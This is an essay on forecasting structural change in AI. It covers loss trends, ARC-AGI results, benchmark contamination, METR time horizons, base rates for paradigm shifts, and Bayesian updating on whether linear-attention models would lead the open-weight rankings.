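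According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Ge and colleagues were therefore probably right that most of the progress in those years came from reasoning, at least at OpenAI. Their forecast has held up less well, because pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, at about the time their paper appeared.

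The loss figures also have weaknesses. Cotra and Denain note that the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it helps isolate the base model but cannot measure anything beyond it.

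The exception for "another breakthrough" makes it hard to say whether the forecast failed. The forecast still holds if better pre-training counts as a breakthrough, but otherwise it missed an important source of progress. Ge and colleagues left it to others to judge whether a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning was likely, but did not define what would count as one. They could have defined one as, for example, a new stage of training that at least triples an existing model's time horizon.

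### What o3 refuted on ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the test now called ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Chollet argued that language models retrieve and recombine patterns from their training, so they would fail when they had to work out an unfamiliar rule. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024.

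In December 2024 a test version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles within the organisers' computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public puzzles, which the organisers had published for that purpose, so it had already seen the format and many of the common ideas. But the hidden puzzles combined ideas in new ways, and memorised answers could not have produced 75%. The claim that a system built on a language model cannot solve unfamiliar puzzles of this type therefore failed a severe test.

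Chollet called the result a breakthrough and said that people would have to update their intuitions about AI, but he did not conclude that the criticism of earlier language models had been wrong. He suggested that o3 was searching through many possible chains of reasoning, in a way that GPT-4 could not match with any amount of computing. OpenAI researchers described their reasoning models more simply, as language models trained with reinforcement learning.

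Chollet had recommended combining language models with a search over programs well before o3, so this is less likely to be a critic's attempt to save a claim after the fact by deciding that the counterexample doesn't count. There was also earlier evidence that search made a large difference. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This reached about 43% on hidden puzzles, using a model that scored about 5% by itself.

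Whether o3 refuted the structural claim depends on what "language model" means:

| Meaning of "language model" | Does o3 count? | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer that produces text one token at a time | Yes | Refuted |
| A network trained mainly to predict text, without reinforcement learning for reasoning | No | Not refuted by o3 |
| Any system with such a network inside it | Yes | Refuted, and Greenblatt's result had already weakened it |

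The middle reading is still plausible. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, scored only about 10% in 2025. OpenAI describes nothing in o3 that would replace the transformer, so o3 belongs to the old paradigm if the forecast is about architecture. If the forecast is about training, whether o3 marks a change of paradigm depends, as it did for o1, on whether an added training stage counts as one.

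Chollet also made a falsifiable prediction that o3 might score below 30% on a second version of the test, even with a lot of computing. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, with puzzles that often require several interacting rules, and the public version of o3 scored under 3%. That version had less computing than the one tested in December, so this was not quite the test Chollet had described. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, so the low scores of 2025 had not shown a lasting limit of reasoning models.

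ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The leading models at the time scored below 1%. The score depends partly on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so a model that wins but takes far more actions gets little credit. A low score in the first month is also weak evidence for a structural limit, because models went from 3% to 84.6% on the previous version in about ten months.

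A high score also doesn't show what architecture a system uses. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle and cannot hold a conversation. It scored about 40% on hidden puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. Success on ARC-AGI is therefore poor evidence that only language models can do this kind of reasoning. Their earlier failure was also poor evidence that they would never be able to do it.

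### Leaked answers and misleading names

A test of new problems works only if the problems are new to the model. Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in the training data. It raises the chance of a high score even if the model lacks the ability being tested, which makes the test less severe. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on easy problems from the site Codeforces, and it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones.

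Checking a benchmark for contamination requires new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models did about as well on both. The old test had overstated some models' ability, but contamination did not explain most of the progress.

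Keeping the test questions hidden only partly solves the problem. When the ARC organisers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, their prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to each number. It had evidently learned a lot about the test, though that doesn't mean it had seen the hidden answers. Familiarity with the typical rules of ARC puzzles could raise its score on new ones without making it better at unfamiliar problems elsewhere.

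Unsolved problems seem to be the safest choice, because they have no known answer to leak. Someone still has to search the literature for earlier solutions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that when AI began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, people suspected that similar solutions had already been published. An overlooked publication can't explain a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, which many mathematicians had worked on for decades.

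A clean test can still measure something other than what its name suggests. A two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever a person does in two hours, though many people read it that way. METR lists several reasons why the two differ. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The people who set the human times were new to each project, so they probably took longer than its regular staff would. Models also did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

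Even within the suite, the time horizon doesn't cleanly separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something besides length was making tasks hard for it. Two models with equal horizons might fail at different kinds of task, and a structural claim could be true of only one of them.

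METR's November update covers some of what the old suite left out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The exponential trend is good evidence of progress on work that a program can check. It is much weaker evidence of progress in judgement, so it can't refute a claim that current training methods fail to teach judgement.

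### Patel's missing ability

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel made a structural argument for long timelines, which was that current models do not learn on the job. A human editor improves over six months by learning an employer's preferences and noticing mistakes, while a model starts each session with the abilities it had on the first day. Written notes help, but Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Developers could train a model for each small task, but a human employee does not need a custom course for every part of the job. Patel saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into existing language models, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

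On 13 November 2026, Patel revised the forecast to say that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, and possibly in a couple of months. Soon afterwards, by 2030, AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that this was at least most of a decade away. Patel changed the forecast mainly because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics, from high-school contests in 2024 to a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026.

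Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still made the structural claim that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems, Patel said, "but it can't be my video editor". The revised forecast is that automated researchers will supply the missing abilities and compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

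The old forecast relied on the beliefs that models lack continual learning, an important ability, and that developers would take many years to add it. The mathematics results provide almost no evidence about the first belief. The Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours, and no agent had to improve over months in the same job. The proof would have been about as likely whether or not models lacked continual learning, so the likelihood ratio for that belief is close to 1.

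The results are relevant to the second belief only if AI research is similar enough to mathematics. Patel argues that it is, because researchers can check many improvements automatically, for example by measuring the loss on unseen text. They also don't need much theory, only a method that works better. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since most of its components were already known. A system that keeps combining known ideas might find the next design sooner than people would.

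Cindy Wu objected on X that defining a good measure is most of the work. Patel replied that some measures don't depend on the current paradigm, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would be a better test of the missing ability than any proof, and ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to it. Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel accepts this for mathematics but thinks it matters less in AI research, where laboratories mainly want better results on measures they already have.

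Evidence from inside the companies supports the second half of the revision better than the Navier–Stokes proof does. Patel cites METR's finding that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration was probably due to its use of AI in research. Anthropic also reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although "leading" a piece of work doesn't mean finding a new learning method.

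The revision moves a structural prediction to an earlier date. Patel used to expect no good substitute for on-the-job learning for years, and now expects automated research to produce one before 2030. If AI with fixed parameters and written notes became better than experts at everything, the new forecast's timing would be right, but the original view of the bottleneck would be wrong. A forecaster should therefore ask separately what AI can do and whether developers had to add a new way of learning.

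### Evidence that separates causes

The most direct way to find out what a component does is to remove it, which engineers call an ablation. This could have helped Ge and colleagues, because users can turn off extended reasoning in some reasoning models and so could run METR's tasks both ways. The results would provide separate data on the base component after October 2024, which would otherwise have to be inferred from the fit. The separation would be imperfect, because reinforcement learning also changes the model's parameters, and those changes remain when the reasoning is off. The test would still lack a comparison with a model that had the same pre-training but no reinforcement learning.

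Matched training runs can vary several components at once. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. Training became 12.0 times as efficient with the newer data and 3.7 times as efficient with the newer recipes. Adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so most of the benefit of newer data did not depend on a newer recipe.

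If Patel and Han had only compared each year's model with the last, they would have seen a single upward trend and could have credited it to architecture. Their grid makes that explanation much harder to defend, but only at a small scale. They point out that large models may depend less on carefully filtered text, and that the main value of a new recipe may be that it makes large training runs possible. Because their oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which was already a transformer, their figure of 3.7 leaves out the change from recurrent networks, which Gundlach and colleagues found grew most valuable with scale. MiniMax also learned before M2 that designs that look equal on easy tests can differ on hard ones.

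A prediction of where a model will fail can be even more informative, because rival causes rarely predict the same failure. Take the claim that a fixed-size memory limits linear attention. Ignoring the function φ, the layer stores the sum of its keys times their values. Looking up the key kⱼ then gives

(kⱼ·kⱼ)vⱼ + Σ(kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ, summed over every other stored key kᵢ.

The first term is the wanted value and the rest is interference. The interference disappears if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space with 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 such keys. A tester can therefore predict that recall will get worse once the text contains many more than 128 facts per memory, and that doubling the width of the keys will move that point. Poor training data could also lower recall, but then there would be no reason for the point to move with the width of the keys. Newer layers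 delete old values to reduce interference, so the shift is a safer prediction than the exact number of facts at which recall gets worse.

Outsiders who can't train or modify a model can still look for evidence that one cause would produce and another would not. If companies were reaching longer time horizons mainly by using more computing on each task, the cost of a task should rise at least as fast as the horizon. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this explanation, and a reader proposed checking it by comparing the doubling times of cost and horizon.

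Companies also adopt methods at different times, which helps to separate a method's effect from industry-wide effects. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of posts on LessWrong, nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests it could be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

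METR's three months inside Anthropic are evidence for the coding-agent explanation, since its researchers could see more than the scores. If reasoning training causes one acceleration per company, OpenAI has already had its own, but if coding agents are responsible, OpenAI should speed up a second time, because its researchers use them heavily too. The fall in its pretraining loss since February 2026 looks like that second acceleration, but the capability indexes don't show a matching break. METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Testing this would require scores for the same models at several fixed limits on answer length.

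## Setting a starting probability and updating it

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of a claim, so a forecaster needs a starting probability before using any of these signals. Forecasters usually get one by choosing a reference class (a set of similar past cases) and finding the base rate (how often the event happened in those cases). For a change of paradigm in AI, two plausible reference classes give starting probabilities of 0.2% and 37%.

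### Jumps in other technologies

The lower figure comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) by the research group AI Impacts. The group studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of transatlantic messages. For each new record, they extended the earlier trend and worked out how many years early the record had come. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years rather than five, so the record came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

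Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Many of the records cover centuries, so the average rate was only about 0.001 jumps per trend per year, or 0.2% over two years. Even this is probably too high for an ordinary technology, since the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

The count also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps equal to at least ten years of progress between 1637 and 1876 if the earlier trend is taken as linear or exponential, and none if it is taken as hyperbolic. The LessWrong forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies (24%). If only a third of those were large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, as its author supposes, the share would be 8%.

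The main problem for structural claims is that AI Impacts measured performance rather than design. AlexNet changed how researchers built systems for recognising images, but AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend (which it had to estimate from two years of contest results). Cable makers replaced copper with optical fibre without causing a ten-year jump in total bandwidth across the Atlantic. Jumps can also happen without a new design. Columbus's second voyage, in ships of a familiar kind, counts as a jump of more than 1,400 years in the speed of transatlantic messages. The 0.2% is therefore a reasonable starting point for a claim that some measure of AI performance will jump a century ahead of its trend, but not for a claim about design.

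### Counting AI's own shifts

The other reference class is AI's own history. AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 make three shifts in 13 years, or 0.23 a year. If shifts arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of none in a given period is e^(−rate × years), so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−rate × years).

For two years, this gives 1 − e^(−0.46), or about 37%.

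That figure covers any change of paradigm. A forecaster estimating the chance that full attention will be replaced should count only changes in sequence architecture, the way a network passes information along a text. AlexNet processed single images and o1 kept the transformer, so only the 2017 shift to transformers counts.

| What counts as a shift | Shifts, 2012–2024 | Chance of another within two years | 95% interval |
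|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 3 | 37% | 9% to 74% |
| Change of sequence architecture | 1 | 14% | 0.4% to 58% |

The intervals are so wide because one or three cases provide very little evidence about a rate. They also leave out the uncertainty about which changes to count. Language researchers had moved to recurrent networks a few years before the transformer, and counting that move as well gives two changes of sequence architecture and a chance of 26%. Counting from 2012 to 2024 also makes shifts look more frequent, because the period starts and ends with one. If the same three shifts were the only ones since 2000, counting from that year would lower the two chances to 21% and 8%.

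The rate may also change over time. There are far more AI researchers than in 2012, which could bring the next shift sooner, but companies have built chips and software around the transformer, which could delay it. Three cases are too few to estimate either effect, so the 14% is best used as a rough starting point that moderately strong evidence can change.

### Six signals before Kimi K3

A past claim with a known outcome shows how updating works. Suppose a forecaster had written on 1 January 2025 that, at some point in the next two years, the strongest open-weight model would use linear or recurrent layers for most of its depth. The reference class is an imperfect fit because a whole field started to change its design in 2017, whereas this claim needs only one leading model to change, so 14% may be too low.

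A probability of 14% is the same as odds of about 1 to 6. The table multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each of six signals. The ratios are illustrative, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

| Date | Signal | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | None yet | – | 14% |
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01, a large hybrid from a company that was not among the leaders | 1.5 | 20% |
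| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next, a hybrid that Alibaba offered alongside its main models | 1.5 | 27% |
| October 2025 | MiniMax M2, a return to full attention | 0.4 | 13% |
| October 2025 | Kimi Linear, which beat full attention in a matched test | 2 | 23% |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, which moved the hybrid into Alibaba's main line | 3 | 47% |
| March 2026 | Olmo Hybrid, with efficient pre-training but mixed results after fine-tuning | 1.3 | 54% |

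Qwen3.5 has the highest ratio because Alibaba was risking its main product. MiniMax M2 slightly more than cancels the first two signals, so after ten months of news the forecaster's estimate would have been just below the starting probability.

### Which open model led

The claim came true in July 2026, five months before its deadline, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 (74%) are linear. In April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro had shared the lead among open models with a score of 54, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. K3 scored 57 on 17 July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) expected it to lead the open models once Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot released them ten days later.

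K3 may not have led for long. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook in October. K3.1 Pro kept K3's linear layers, and Moonshot released the model's weights in November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

In early December 2026, K3.1 Pro was still the strongest model that anyone could download. MiniMax's new M4 matched its score of 47 on the current version of the index, which uses different tests from the July version. 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) gives both scores. MiniMax had not yet published M4's weights, so Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page lists it as proprietary. The company has promised to release them after safety evaluations. Mo (2026), in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*,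 expected this to take a few weeks.

M4 has no linear layers; MiniMax reports that all 68 of its attention layers are sparse. If MiniMax releases the weights before 1 January 2027, M4 could share first place with a mostly linear model. A different ranking might put M4 ahead, since it leads the open models for coding and agent tasks on Arena, a public leaderboard, according to *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026). A claim about which model leads on 1 January would therefore still be undecided. The forecaster's claim is already true only because it says "at some time in the next two years".

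### Signals with shared causes

Multiplying the six ratios assumes that the signals are independent once we know whether the claim is true, but these signals weren't. In March 2026 Interconnects listed recent hybrids from Alibaba, Moonshot, NVIDIA and IBM and wrote that the trend seemed to be "getting adopted everywhere at once".

Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Olmo Hybrid all use Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Delta Attention is a refinement of it. If that layer had a serious weakness in very large models, four of the five favourable signals would have lost most of their value at once. All the developers also needed to store less data for long texts, and linear layers are only one way to do that. For M4, MiniMax instead kept attention, made it sparse, and moved most of the stored keys and values from the chips' scarce fast memory to solid-state drives. This shared need therefore made hybrids more likely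 even in a future where another design took the lead.

The exact way to combine two related signals is to multiply the ratio for the first by the ratio for the second given that the first has happened. For example, a ratio of 3 might be fair for Qwen3.5 if nobody knew about Qwen3-Next. But once Alibaba had released Qwen3-Next and it worked well, the company might have had a 60% chance of putting the design into its main line if the claim was true and a 40% chance if it was false, so the ratio for Qwen3.5 would be only 1.5.

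Estimating such probabilities for a long chain of signals is hard. A cruder method is to replace each ratio above one with its square root. This gives the right answer when two signals are duplicates, because √r × √r = r and the pair counts once, but it discards half of the evidence, on a logarithmic scale, when they are independent. Five favourable signals are in effect treated as two and a half independent ones.

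| Treatment of the five favourable signals | Probability before Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Independent: use the full ratios | 54% |
| Partly dependent: use square roots | 22% |
| Five copies of one signal: use fifth roots | 11% |

All three rows keep MiniMax M2's ratio at 0.4 because it was the only unfavourable signal on the list and no similar signal overlapped with it. That choice is debatable, since MiniMax's problems with linear attention partly concerned its own older layer. Taking the square root of 0.4 as well would give 31% instead of 22%.

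The assumption about dependence therefore affects the final odds more than any single signal does. Doubling or halving one of the six ratios would change those odds by a factor of two, while the odds in the first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of about ten.

### What one outcome can show

The claim came true, so the 54% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.21 and the 22% forecast gets 0.61. This single success is only mild evidence that the forecaster should have used the full ratios, because an event with a 22% chance happens more than one time in five. The outcome was about 2.5 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Someone who had thought the two treatments equally good should now give the first about a 71% chance of being better, and should not discard the second.

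The result also depended on when one company released its models. If Moonshot had held back both K3 models until January 2027 and no similar model had taken the lead, the scores would have been 0.29 and 0.05. Those scores would have favoured the square roots, even though the earlier signals would have been just as dependent on one another.

Telling the two treatments apart takes many questions. If one treatment gives the true probability every time and the other is wrong by 32 percentage points, their Brier scores will differ by about 0.10 on average, but chance typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.3. A forecaster would need roughly 25 to 40 independent questions before the average difference was likely to be twice its standard error. Structural questions about AI are rarely independent, so in practice the forecaster would need more.

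Hindsight is a worse problem for the example. Anyone who chooses ratios in December 2026 already knows that Moonshot's hybrid won. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended gave that ending a higher probability, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. The same bias could affect the ratios in the table. Lowering the ratio for Qwen3.5 from 3 to 2 and for Kimi Linear from 2 to 1.5 would be easy to justify, and would reduce the final probability from 54% to 37%.

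Hindsight also affects which signals are included. Raschka reviewed ten open-weight releases from January and February 2026, and only three of them, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen3.5 and Ling 2.5, had linear layers. The worked update includes one of those three and none of the other seven. One important omission is GLM-5, a newly trained flagship with 744 billion parameters, for which Z.ai chose sparse attention. It was among the strongest open models of that winter. Including it with a likelihood ratio of 0.7 would lower the estimate from 54% to 45%.

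Kimi K2.5's lack of linear layers should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Moonshot built the model by training K2 further, so it could not easily have changed the architecture, even though it had published Kimi Linear three months earlier.

Past cases are still useful for practice if whoever chooses the ratios doesn't know the outcome. One option is to ask an older language model for the ratios, choosing one whose training data ends before the event. Open-weight models are convenient for this because their developers cannot withdraw or update a downloaded copy. The tester should first check that the model's answers don't reveal knowledge of the outcome, and someone else should choose the list of signals.

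### When an expected signal does not come

Most days bring no signal, and that is evidence too. Let s be the probability that a signal would have appeared by now if the claim is true, and f the probability that it would have appeared if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio for silence is

(1 − s)/(1 − f).

Suppose none of the six signals had happened, and the forecaster was waiting for a leading developer to release a large open model made mostly of linear layers. If the claim is true, such a release must come before the deadline, so s must reach 100% by then. A developer could still release such a model if the claim is false, because the model might not take the lead. The values of s and f below are invented.

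| No release by | s | f | Ratio for silence | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 20% | 5% | 0.84 | 12% |
| 30 June 2026 | 50% | 10% | 0.56 | 8% |
| 30 September 2026 | 80% | 15% | 0.24 | 4% |
| 30 November 2026 | 95% | 18% | 0.06 | 1% |

A first year without a flagship that uses the design is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a developer that started on the design in early 2025 would need many months to get from a small model to a flagship. If there is still none in the last few months, the evidence is much stronger. The actual history supports some patience. In April 2026, with two-thirds of the forecast period gone, Kimi K2.6 still shared the lead without linear layers, and three months later the release of K3 settled the claim.

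Each row starts again from 14% because its ratio covers the whole period since January 2025. Multiplying the four ratios together would count the absence of any sign in the first year four times.

A forecaster who can't estimate s and f can put the remaining time into the base-rate formula instead. At a rate of one shift in 13 years, the probability is 14% with two years left, 7% with one year, 4% with six months and 2% with three months. The formula assumes that a release is equally likely at any time, so it lowers the probability more than the table does in the first year. Either method is acceptable, but using both on the same question would count the silence twice.

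A lack of news is also weak evidence when a change would probably have gone unreported. In March 2026, Interconnects offered "a total guess" that there was about an even chance that at least one of the three leading closed models was built on recurrent layers. Suppose a company that had built such a model would disclose it within a year only 10% of the time. A year without a disclosure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and the 50% should fall only to 47%. The silence doesn't prove that the companies still use ordinary transformers, though people who follow closed models sometimes treat it as proof.

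### Claims amended after a failure

When a predicted change hasn't happened by its deadline, the person who predicted it often revises the claim, which can be reasonable. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists rarely give up a theory after one failed prediction, and that they are sometimes right not to. They usually keep the theory's core and change one of the assumptions around it. Lakatos called such a change progressive if the new version makes predictions the old one did not and at least some of them come true. He called it degenerating if it only explains away the failure.

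The astronomers who proposed an unseen planet to explain the path of Uranus made a progressive change, because it gave observers a place to point a telescope. If they had instead said that Newton's laws hold everywhere except near Uranus, nobody could have learned anything new from the claim.

Suppose a forecaster predicted that transformers would lose the lead by 2027, then learns that the judge counts K3.1 Pro as a transformer and replies that the prediction was about full attention. By itself, this amendment is degenerating, because K3.1 Pro's design was already public. It becomes a serious new claim if the forecaster adds that by the end of 2028 none of the five strongest open-weight models will have full attention in more than a tenth of its layers, which could easily turn out to be false. The opposing side can make the same mistake by calling each successful replacement "just another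 kind of attention", which lets it claim that the transformer has survived, no matter what developers build.

A forecaster can handle amendments fairly by scoring the original claim as written and treating the amended one as a new claim with its own deadline and starting probability. The evidence that prompted the amendment should not then raise the new claim's probability, because the forecaster worded the claim to fit that evidence, as when someone rewords a claim to include K3.1 Pro.

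The most common way to amend a prediction is to move its deadline, which can produce an impressive success without any insight. For example, someone might predict a new sequence architecture within two years, and repeat the prediction every two years until it comes true. If such shifts happen once every 13 years on average, there is a 54% chance that one of the first five predictions will succeed. People may then remember the success and forget the failures, unless there is a full record. Someone who gave 80% each time and was right only on the fifth attempt has an average Brier score of 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

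### Writing the ratios down in advance

Most of these problems are smaller if the forecaster chooses the ratios before the signals arrive. A useful record can fit on one page:

1. **Write two probabilities for each signal,** one if the claim is true and one if it is false. The same two numbers also fix the ratio for the opposite result. If a company has a 60% chance of adopting a design in the first case and 20% in the second, a next main model without the design has a ratio of 0.5, and the forecaster can't ignore it later.
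2. **List developers before listing signals.** A forecaster who decides in January to follow the next flagship from each of eight companies has to count all eight, including the ones that change nothing.
3. **Group signals that share a cause.** For each group, write down how much the second and third signals will count once the first has appeared. If that is too difficult, choose a rule such as the square root and apply it to favourable and unfavourable groups alike.
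4. **Set a limit for surprises.** Some important signals will not be on the list. The forecaster could ask someone who doesn't know the current probability to estimate the ratio, and allow no unlisted signal a ratio above 3 or below one-third unless it nearly settles the claim.
5. **Set dates for reviewing silence,** with s and f for each date. Without them, people tend to notice a missing signal only when they already want to change their minds.

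If a ratio on the list later turns out to be badly wrong, the forecaster can keep two running totals, one with the original ratio and one with the corrected ratio, and score both at the end. After a few dozen questions, comparing the scores will show whether the corrections helped.
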